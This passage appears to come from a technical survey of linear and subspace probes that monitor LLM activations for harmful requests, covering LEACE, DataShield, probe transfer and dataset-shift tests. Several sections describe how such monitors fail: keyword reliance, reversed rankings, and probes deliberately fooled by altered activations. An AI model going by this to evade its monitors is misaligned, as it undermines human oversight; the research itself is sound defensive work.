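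*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the theorem covers loss but not AUROC. For example, if nine in ten harmful prompts score 1, the rest score −9, and every harmless prompt scores 0, then both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

### LEACE and its slanted projection

LEACE equalises the class averages while changing the activations as little as possible. It first whitens the data, transforming it to vary equally in all directions. It then projects the data perpendicularly onto a subspace and undoes the whitening. In the original space, the result is an oblique projection, which moves each point onto the subspace at a slant.

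For two classes, the subspace that LEACE finds is the line along the mean difference δ. If f is Fisher's direction and x is an activation measured from the overall average, LEACE's formula reduces to

Px = δ × (f·x)/(f·δ)

So the projected point always lies along the mean difference, but Fisher's direction determines how far along and on which side. In the earlier example with a harm feature and a word cue, δ was (2, 2) and f was (1, 4). Take a prompt at (3, −1), which is very harmful but contains few alarming words. A perpendicular projection onto δ gives (1, 1), on the harmful side. LEACE's projection gives (−0.2, −0.2), on the harmless side, because f weights the cue four times as heavily as the harm feature.

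A two-class probe that uses LEACE's projection ranks prompts in exactly the same order as Fisher's discriminant and picks up the same correlated features. LEACE's advantage is in erasure. It removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT's activations, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

### From a projection to a score

A projection onto a subspace is a vector, so a subspace probe needs a rule that turns the projection into a number. The table shows four such rules applied to the activation x = (2, 1, 3) from the first example and to −x.

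| Scoring rule | Score of x | Score of −x |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate on u₁ | 2 | −2 |
| Squared length of the projection onto the plane | 13 | 13 |
| Share of squared length along u₁ minus share along u₂ | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Classifier on both coordinates, with weights 1 and −1 | −1 | 1 |

The simplest rule, which LAT uses, scores a prompt by a single coordinate. The score keeps the coordinate's sign, so it can put harmful and harmless prompts at opposite ends of a line.

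The squared length, 2² + 3² = 13, measures how much of the activation lies in the subspace but loses the sign. If harmful and harmless prompts lie equally far from the origin on opposite sides, they get the same score. The score is a quadratic function of the activation, so a linear probe can't reproduce it. Quadratic scores can be useful when the answer depends on how two features combine. On a task that required checking if two tokens agreed, Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes had AUROCs 0.17 to 0.20 higher than linear ones.

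The third rule comes from Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, who wanted to find training examples that would make a model less safe. They started with harmful instructions, each paired with an unsafe and a safe response. For each kind of response, they computed the average of hhᵀ, where h is the activation at the last token, and kept the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as a basis. This is like PCA without subtracting the average. The alignment of a new activation with a basis U is the share of its squared length that lies in that subspace:

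φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

The risk score is the alignment with the unsafe subspace minus the alignment with the safe one, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If u₁ is the unsafe direction and u₂ the safe one, x scores 4/14 − 9/14 = −0.36.

The score can't distinguish an activation h from its mirror image −h, because hhᵀ is the same for both, and taking a difference doesn't change this. If the unsafe activations were mirror images of the safe ones, the two subspaces would be identical and every example would score zero. The method therefore works only if the two classes lie along different lines through the origin. Not subtracting the average may help, since two groups whose averages point in different directions tend to have different leading eigenvectors.

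Wu and colleagues averaged the scores from three models, removed the riskiest examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Phi-3-medium complied with 62.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark after fine-tuning on the full set, compared with 17.2% after this filtering and 25.1% with the best competing filter. They attribute some of the gain to using subspaces instead of a single average direction, but pooling three models could also explain it. They also scored training data in advance, which is easier than catching attackers who adapt.

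The last rule is to train an ordinary classifier on the projected coordinates. Yoo and Skapars did this with logistic regression. If the classifier's weights are v, then

score = v·(Uᵀx) + b = (Uv)·x + b

This is a linear probe with the weights w = Uv, which always lie in the subspace. In the table's last row, v = (1, −1) gives w = (1, −0.6, −0.8), and w·x is −1, as before. So an unrestricted linear probe can compute anything this kind of subspace probe can. The restriction only changes what the probe learns from limited data. The 450 prompts in XSTest are too few to determine 4,096 weights, but they are normally enough to determine 100.

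The harm and cue example shows how much the choice of subspace affects a probe's performance. Suppose we add a third coordinate, prompt length, with a variance of 25 and no relation to harm. The first principal component is then length, so a probe that uses only that component performs at chance. The second component has direction (1, 0.69) in the harm and cue coordinates. A Fisher probe that uses both components gives length no weight, and its AUROC is 0.988 in training and 0.909 when the cue becomes uninformative. With all three components, the probe can use the full Fisher direction again, and its AUROC is 0.999 in training and 0.736 when the cue becomes uninformative.

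Dropping the third component helped because the harm feature varied more than the cue. If the cue's variance within each class were 4 instead of 0.25, the second component would be (1, 3.3). The two-component probe would then have an AUROC of 0.82 in training and 0.58 when the cue is uninformative, compared with 0.943 and 0.897 for the full probe. PCA keeps whatever varies most, which may be the concept or the cue. Researchers have to test whether projection helps with real shifts.

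A classifier on projected coordinates can also lose the sign, and Campos and colleagues discarded it deliberately for one of their two predictions. They chose a subspace by copying part of one activation into another and checking whether the model's answer changed, then trained logistic regression on the coordinates in that subspace. They used the classifier's probability directly to predict whether a program was correct. To predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict could be trusted, they used the distance of that probability from one half, so a confident "no" counted as much as a confident "yes".

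### What a subspace contains and what it leaves out

Researchers often describe a subspace as "the" representation of a concept because a classifier works well inside it. Naowarat and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, and propose four measures:

- Retention is a classifier's accuracy at predicting the concept from inside the subspace.
- Leakage is its accuracy at predicting the concept from what remains after erasing the subspace.
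- Purity is a classifier's error rate at predicting some other concept from inside the subspace.
- Interference is its error rate at predicting that other concept from what remains.

A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. For a harmfulness probe, the other concept could be the presence of alarming words. High purity would then mean that the subspace gives a linear probe little information about whether such words are present.

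Naowarat and colleagues tested two networks: BERT, an older language model, and HuBERT, which processes speech. In BERT, the concepts were the gender and profession of the people in short biographies. In HuBERT, they were the speech sound (phone) in each short stretch of audio and the speaker's identity. Each concept served as the "other concept" for its partner. All figures below are percentages, and the "ideal" rows come from the full activation or from always guessing the most common class.

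| Concept | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | Ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Phone | Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
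| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | Ideal | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |

BERT encodes gender redundantly. In the gender rows, a new classifier still reached 98.7% accuracy after the researchers erased the subspace that logistic regression had found. So even if one harmfulness probe's direction has some property, such as being perpendicular to a refusal direction, the direction of another equally accurate probe might not.

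The study also included Fisher's discriminant and a method that, for two classes, uses the mean difference. LEACE's retention and purity match those of Fisher's discriminant to within 0.3 points on all four concepts, and its leakage and interference match those of the mean-difference method to within 0.1. This pattern is expected from the two-class formula above, because LEACE reads an activation along Fisher's direction but erases along the mean difference.

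The proof that LEACE has no leakage applies only to the data used to estimate the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. Leakage for phones was then 29.6%, compared with 7.8% from guessing. For gender it was 58.6%, compared with 53.5% from guessing, and it rose to 68.5% in versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions. If a probe still works on new data after a concept is erased with LEACE, that doesn't show the information is stored nonlinearly, because the erasure may have been incomplete.

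The perfect purity scores for gender are less impressive than they look, because the gender subspace is essentially one-dimensional and a single number could hardly identify one of 28 professions. Testing whether the profession subspace reveals gender is more demanding. A classifier could predict gender with 86.5% accuracy from the profession subspace that logistic regression found, so that subspace also contained a good deal of information about gender. A harmfulness subspace might similarly capture the presence of alarming words.

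Speaker identity was the hardest concept to contain, because the test used different speakers from those used to estimate the subspace. With 40 estimation speakers, LEACE's leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. Naowarat and colleagues then used 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions, up to HuBERT's full 768.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
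| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

A larger subspace captures more of the concept but also more unrelated information. At 500 dimensions, hardly any speaker information remains outside the subspace, but a classifier using only the subspace can identify phones (speech sounds) about 70% of the time. Harmfulness may behave more like speaker identity than like gender, because new kinds of harmful request keep appearing and any training set is only a sample of them. This is only an analogy, since BERT and HuBERT are small, older networks that don't hold conversations, and none of the four concepts concerns safety.

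### Subspaces for harm

The closest equivalent for harmful requests suggests a much smaller subspace. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the output of its attention blocks. Each probe was trained on 10 harmful prompts from its category and 10 safe prompts from Alpaca. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

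Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 weight vectors, applied SVD and counted how many directions were needed to account for 95% of the total squared length. One direction was enough in every layer except the second-to-last. If the weight vectors are about equally long, the typical cosine similarity between two of them must be about 0.95, so the 55 probes in each of those layers point in nearly the same direction.

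The probes may resemble one another because Llama has a general direction for harm, or because all 55 learned the difference between two datasets, since each separated the same dataset of harmful questions from Alpaca. With so few prompts per category, the training data gave little basis for the probes to differ. The highest-scoring words support the second explanation. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, and both lists included "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". On unfamiliar data, with HarmBench as the harmful set and school mathematics problems as the safe one, the probes' combined accuracy averaged 65%.

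The single direction also doesn't contain all the information about harm. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were also highly accurate. This is high leakage in Naowarat and colleagues' terms, as with logistic regression in BERT. The low rank is therefore a property of the probes this training procedure produces, and the model's representation of harm could have many more dimensions.

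Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety and found none in five Llama and Qwen models. Most of their experiments concerned weights. They took the change in a model's weights during safety training, found its leading directions, and projected later fine-tuning updates onto them. Updates along these directions had stronger effects than updates along random ones, but they increased both mathematical ability and harmful behaviour. Removing these directions from an update that mixed useful and harmful training reduced the useful and harmful effects together.

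In their last experiment, they ran 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models, and found the leading directions of each set of activations. They measured the overlap between two sets with bases Q₁ and Q₂ as ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂). The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in each basis. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. If harmful prompts had a subspace of their own, the two harmful sets should have overlapped most with each other, but in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set.

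Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models. Their activation experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because overlap doesn't depend on which side of the origin a point is on. Suppose activations from harmful prompts cluster around +5 along some direction and those from harmless prompts around −5. Both sets have the same leading direction, so their overlap is 1, yet a linear probe along that direction separates them perfectly.

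The experiment does count against the idea that harmful prompts occupy a region that contains no other prompts, and so against scoring live prompts by squared length alone. *DataShield* may avoid this problem because it compares safe and unsafe responses to the same harmful instructions, and those responses differ in what the model does as well as in topic. A probe with a signed score can still work when harmful and harmless prompts share a subspace, as long as the two classes stay on opposite sides when the prompts come from a different source.

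## Probes for harmful requests: meaning or wording

Probes for harmful requests often fail on prompts from sources outside their training data, possibly because they detect the usual wording of such requests instead of the harm. In most public datasets, the harmful prompts share vocabulary and style, and a probe gives weight to any feature that reliably accompanies the label in training.

The published results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues conclude that these probes learn surface patterns. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, however, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. Much of the disagreement comes from which prompts the researchers compared.

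### From 98% accuracy to near zero

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines as probes, using the activation of each prompt's last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from datasets used in training but missed most harmful prompts from a dataset that wasn't.

For the tests on unfamiliar data, the probes were trained on ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. There were 14 probes, one for each combination of the seven models and two harmful datasets. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of six probes flagged in HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and in Dolly, which contains harmless ones.

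| Model | Malicious training set | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |

These figures all depend on a fixed threshold, which may have been wrong for the new data. But nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Harmless prompts were overrepresented among those probes' highest scores, and a misplaced threshold can't explain that ranking error.

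For the better probes, rough estimates from the Gaussian formula for AUROC suggest that most of the collapse comes from poorer ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of Dolly. If the scores in both sets are Gaussian with the same spread, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.87 and the AUROC is about 0.73. The probe's accuracy on the two sets averaged 64% at the original threshold and would be about 67% at the best possible one, so the misplaced threshold accounts for only about three points of the lost accuracy. For the ForbiddenQuestions probe on HarmBench, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.54. That probe caught 7.5% of the harmful prompts. A lower threshold would catch more, but false alarms would rise almost as fast.

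### Which patterns the probes learned

Wang and colleagues found that naive Bayes classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. These classifiers estimate the probability that a text belongs to a class using only how often its words and short phrases occur in each class. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Wording is therefore enough to tell the datasets apart, though the probes may not rely on it.

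The test with harmless rewrites of malicious prompts, mentioned earlier, is better evidence. GPT-4o made substitutions that turned the prompts in four malicious datasets into harmless ones. The researchers then tested probes from three models, with either Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless class in the probes' training data. In all 24 combinations, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious.

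GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their meaning but changing the sentence structure. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of AdvBench rewrites that the probe flagged fell from 79% to 4%. Across the three models and two datasets, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. The content was harmless before and after paraphrasing, so the difference must come from how the prompts were written.

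The substitutions may have exaggerated the effect. One example in the instructions to GPT-4o changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes", so some of the rewrites were probably strange, and paraphrasing them would tend to remove the strangeness as well as change the sentence structure. A complementary test would be to paraphrase the harmful originals. A probe that still flagged them would be detecting harm as well as phrasing.

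Individual words matter too. On the safe prompts of XSTest, which contain alarming words, the probes' false-positive rate was between 40% and 80%.

Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the rewritten prompts. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already had 94–98% accuracy on familiar data, so simple cues must be enough to separate the datasets. The first-layer probes flagged 23–33% of AdvBench prompts, and the last-layer probes flagged 34–43%.

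When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models themselves correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in each dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes' failure therefore comes from what they learned from their training data, or from where researchers took the activations, and doesn't show that the models lack the concept.

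### An AUROC below 0.5

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop in performance. Removing highly predictive words from the prompts cut the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. The paper concludes that the probes are "sophisticated keyword counters".

An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one nine times in ten. Reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.90, so the scores still contain plenty of information about which class a prompt came from. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered activations to fool their probes. The AUROC fell almost to zero, which they likewise describe as a reversed ranking rather than erased information.

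This complicates the keyword explanation. Removing "bomb" from "How do I make a bomb?" removes most of the harm as well as the cue, so even a perfectly faithful probe would do worse. But if the deletions had only removed information, the AUROC should have fallen towards 0.5. For it to fall below 0.10, something in the remaining text must consistently push the scores of harmful prompts below those of harmless ones. In the earlier example with a harm feature and a word cue, Fisher's discriminant had an AUROC of 0.03 when harmless prompts contained more alarming words than harmful ones. Something similar could happen here if the deletions took more alarming words out of harmful prompts than harmless ones. Length or broken grammar could also be responsible.

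So the result is strong evidence that the probes depended on surface features, but it doesn't measure how much they also responded to harm. A better test keeps the same words in both classes and varies the intent. *The Illusion of Intent* also includes such pairs, and ordinary probes had trouble with them.

### Prompts with matched words

XSTest similarly contrasts 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe counterparts that contain the same alarming words. The safe prompts fall into ten types, such as words with two meanings, figurative language, and questions about historical events.

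Tsatsos grouped each safe type of prompt with its unsafe counterpart, which made eight groups, then trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. A probe tested on questions about killing a person or a Python process had therefore seen no prompts of either type in training. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of four base models, which have not yet had chat training.

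The text-only baselines were also logistic regressions, but trained on counts of words or characters. One that used single words had an AUROC of 0.68, and prompt length alone gave 0.51. The best baseline used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.73, so the matching doesn't remove every textual clue. The probes beat it by an average of 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the model, and were ahead in all eight groups for all four models. The alarming words in the held-out prompts appear in both classes, so a list of forbidden words can't easily explain this margin.

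The margin was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. Its "hard" subset has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were judged safe by automated moderation, and its "toxic" subset has 655 prompts judged harmful. The probes, trained on all of XSTest, separated the two subsets with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text-only classifier. The probe's advantage was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

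With the threshold at zero, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of the hard prompts, so a filter using this threshold would block roughly a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt looks harmful. Some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels, since moderation models also have trouble with borderline prompts.

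Separately, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because these had lower scores overall.

### Surviving a change of model

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of the model it was trained on. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1.

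The change in the probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. Yet the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, rotated by 30–35° in the distilled models and 17–34° in the chat models.

A rotation of this size weakens a probe less than the angle might suggest. Suppose a probe's weights lie along the base model's safety direction, the successor's safety direction is at an angle θ to it, and activations in each class vary equally in all directions. The gap between the classes' average scores is then cos θ times what a probe along the successor's own direction would give. The spread is the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also multiplied by cos θ.

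The distilled Llama model had a rotation of 35.1°, and cos 35.1° is 0.82. A new probe trained on that model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.09. Multiplying that ratio by 0.82 gives a predicted ratio of 1.71, or an AUROC of 0.886. The transferred probe did slightly better, at 0.897. In all four distilled models, the transferred probes kept more of the separation than the angle predicted, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probes' actual weights and so didn't affect their scores.

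This result is useful to anyone who has to monitor a series of related models, but it is little evidence of whether the probes detect harm or wording. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as the safety directions, so a direction for alarming words could survive as well as one for harm.

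In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. But a comparison probe for whether a request was longer than usual also kept a median of 99% of its separation at that token.

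A probe that transfers well may still need a new threshold. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes flagged 38–68% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 29–42% on the base models.

### One direction from 100 examples

Llorente-Saguer found a direction for harm in models from four families, with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. Each family had three versions: a base model, a chat model, and an "abliterated" model, made by removing the direction that leads a model to refuse requests. The training data were 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. For each coordinate, the probe used the highest value among the prompt's tokens.

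The best method started from the mean difference and adjusted it to maximise a smooth approximation of AUROC. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, its probes averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The unadjusted mean difference had a nearly equal AUROC of 0.975, but caught 71% of harmful prompts at the same false positive rate.

The abliterated models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of the chat models', which suggests that the probes weren't just detecting that a model was about to refuse. Directions from base models also usually worked on their chat versions. The exception was Gemma-3, where chat training rotated the direction by 73°. The base model's mean-difference probe then caught only 18% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives, compared with 75% for a newly trained one.

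The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer combined the tokens. Using the last token of the chat-formatted prompt instead of the maximum over tokens gave a direction about 73° away, and both directions detected harmful prompts well. Llorente-Saguer therefore doesn't claim to have found the feature that the models use to recognise harm.

Most surprisingly, the probes performed well on unfamiliar datasets. They separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an average AUROC of 0.961, although Wang and colleagues' probes had detected at most 31% of HarmBench requests.

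### How the datasets explain the disagreement

AdvBench prompts all end with a full stop, while the Alpaca prompts in this dataset almost never do, so a classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this cue by deleting the punctuation from every prompt, but differences in style remained.

Those differences probably explain much of the contradiction over HarmBench. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of direct instructions, so a probe trained on one is tested on similar phrasing in the other. Wang and colleagues instead trained on harmful questions, with Alpaca's instructions as the harmless class. If their probes learned to associate questions with harm and instructions with safety, they would classify HarmBench's instructions as safe and flag some of the ordinary questions in Dolly, which fits the pattern in the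 first table. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is also consistent with the effect of paraphrasing.

Llorente-Saguer's test against XSTest is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. It compared harmful instructions from other datasets with XSTest's safe prompts, which are mostly questions, and left out XSTest's own unsafe prompts. The average AUROC for HarmBench was 0.979 against XSTest's safe prompts and 0.961 against Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The alarming words in XSTest's safe prompts should have made them harder to tell apart from harmful ones, so something else about them, perhaps their form, must have made them easy to recognise as harmless.

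In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested nearly the same method on five larger models with more closely matched prompts. The main test set has 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair share a topic and have similar framing, but ask for different actions. For example, one might ask for help analysing malware after an authorised incident, and the other for help preparing it for an attack. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every one by hand.

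The table compares this with the other results. The models and probe designs vary, so small differences mean little.

| Study | Training data | Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | AdvBench, Alpaca | AdvBench | XSTest | 0.996–0.999 |
| Llorente-Saguer | AdvBench, Alpaca | HarmBench | Alpaca | 0.96 (average) |
| Cao and colleagues | AdvBench, HarmBench, Dolly, Alpaca | Two unfamiliar sets | Ordinary requests from two unfamiliar sets | 0.83–0.96 |
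| Tsatsos | XSTest | XSTest, unfamiliar types | XSTest, same alarming words | 0.88–0.93 |
| Cao and colleagues | AdvBench, HarmBench, Dolly, Alpaca | Two unfamiliar sets | OR-Bench hard | 0.67–0.93 |
| Schwarz | AdvBench, Alpaca | Matched pairs | Matched pairs, same topic | 0.70–0.86 |
| Tsatsos | XSTest | OR-Bench toxic | OR-Bench hard | 0.67–0.84 |

A probe's AUROC is close to 1 when harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, wording and source, and tends to fall as the prompts become more alike. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the near-perfect separation on their prompts comes from the harmful and harmless ones having different sources. Prompt length wasn't the main cue, because their probes still had AUROCs of at least 0.999 on 202 pairs with identical word counts.

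Even in the hardest tests, the AUROC is well above 0.5. In Schwarz's matched pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner 83–93% of the time, more often than it outscored a random harmless request. The probes therefore respond to what the user is asking for. But the topic also affects the score, so a harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful request about something else.

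Schwarz also measured how much of the error came from the threshold. A threshold that caught about 95% of AdvBench-style prompts flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69–99% of the harmless ones. Choosing a new threshold on some pairs and testing it on others still left an average error rate of 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors therefore came both from the misplaced threshold and from the probes' failure to reliably score harmful requests above harmless ones. For logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, the threshold was instead too strict, and they caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests.

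### What the comparison with text shows

Studies also disagree about whether activations are more informative than the text. Li and colleagues tested probes on an external set of labelled prompts and got AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.61 for a word-count classifier. But Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that word counts outperformed an existing probe, Latent Guard, in all 15 models they tried. Latent Guard scores a prompt by whether its activations are more similar to the average activation for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. The study's test prompts were reworded requests, some with persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers.

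Mishra and colleagues also tried ordinary linear probes, which did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings. These embeddings come from a small separate model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. A classifier that uses them can recognise synonyms that weren't in its training data, unlike one that counts words. So a probe that beats word counts may have learned something about meaning, but that doesn't show it uses information about harm that a much smaller model couldn't provide.

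Similar caution applies to tests that disguise the words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models still reached AUROCs of up to 0.99 on models fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters. The probes can't have been matching the characters in the prompt, but they could still have been responding to the decoded words, which a model that has learned a cipher may represent internally. The same paper found that probes scoring text as it arrives gave too many false alarms on harmless prompts with sensitive biological terms.

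Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, report that linear probes work in several domains and 16 non-English languages. If the same probe worked in all of them, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't rely on a fixed vocabulary. Probes trained separately for each language, however, could learn that language's own alarming words.

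The token position at which a probe reads activations also affects what it detects. Cao and colleagues compared probes at the last token of the request with probes at the last token before the model's answer, when the model is about to refuse or comply. At the later position, the probes flagged 97–99% of unfamiliar harmful requests but also 47–83% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which models tend to refuse. At the last token of the request, they flagged 27–51% of the harmful requests and only 1–6% of the hard prompts. The later probes seem to detect whether the model is likely to refuse, while the earlier ones respond more to the request's content but miss more harmful requests at their original thresholds.

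Better training pairs can help. Probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested. In a small pilot study, a similar method described in *The Illusion of Intent* did substantially better than standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary. The activations contain information about the requested action, but training a probe on AdvBench and Alpaca does little to isolate it, because topic and phrasing already separate those datasets.

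## What happens to probes when the data change

A linear probe's weights and threshold stay fixed after training, so if it performs differently on new data, the activations must have changed. When the scores in each class are roughly Gaussian, three properties determine its performance: the gap between the classes' average scores, w·δ; the spread of scores within each class, √(wᵀΣw); and the overall level of the scores, or offset. If every activation moves by the same vector m, every score moves by w·m, which is equivalent to adding w·m to the constant b.

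The table shows how each change affects the mean-difference probe from the example with a harm feature and a word cue. The probe's threshold starts midway between the two classes.

| Change in the new data | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.994 | 96% | 4% |
| Every score falls by 2 | 0.994 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| The gap halves | 0.897 | 81% | 19% |
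| The spread doubles | 0.897 | 81% | 19% |

Moving the threshold fully corrects a change in offset, but it can't correct a smaller gap or a larger spread. The last two rows are identical, so a lower AUROC doesn't show which of those two changes occurred.

### New datasets

The main risk with a new dataset is that the gap between the classes shrinks, because cues that separated them in training may be missing or reversed. Researchers usually shuffle the prompts from all their datasets together and hold out a random share for testing. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing, which hides the problem.

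*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a change in the data affects probes, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that the model processes.

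Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17. Six of those contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing which of these 11 datasets a prompt came from is enough to know its label. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from its last-layer activation was right 89% of the time.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a probe on 16 of 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each had been left out once.

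| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious–harmless pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results varied widely around the averages. When the datasets were held out, the Llama probe caught 99% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent but only 43% of HarmBench, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of InjecAgent. Accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset that contains both malicious and harmless examples.

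Some of the fall in AUROC may come from offsets between the probes' scores. AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out tests. Each test used a different probe, and if one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if both rank prompts well.

It is also unclear which cues are responsible. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to check how the probe's weights changed when a dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign. But deleting all 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples or projecting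 out the directions that identify datasets, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

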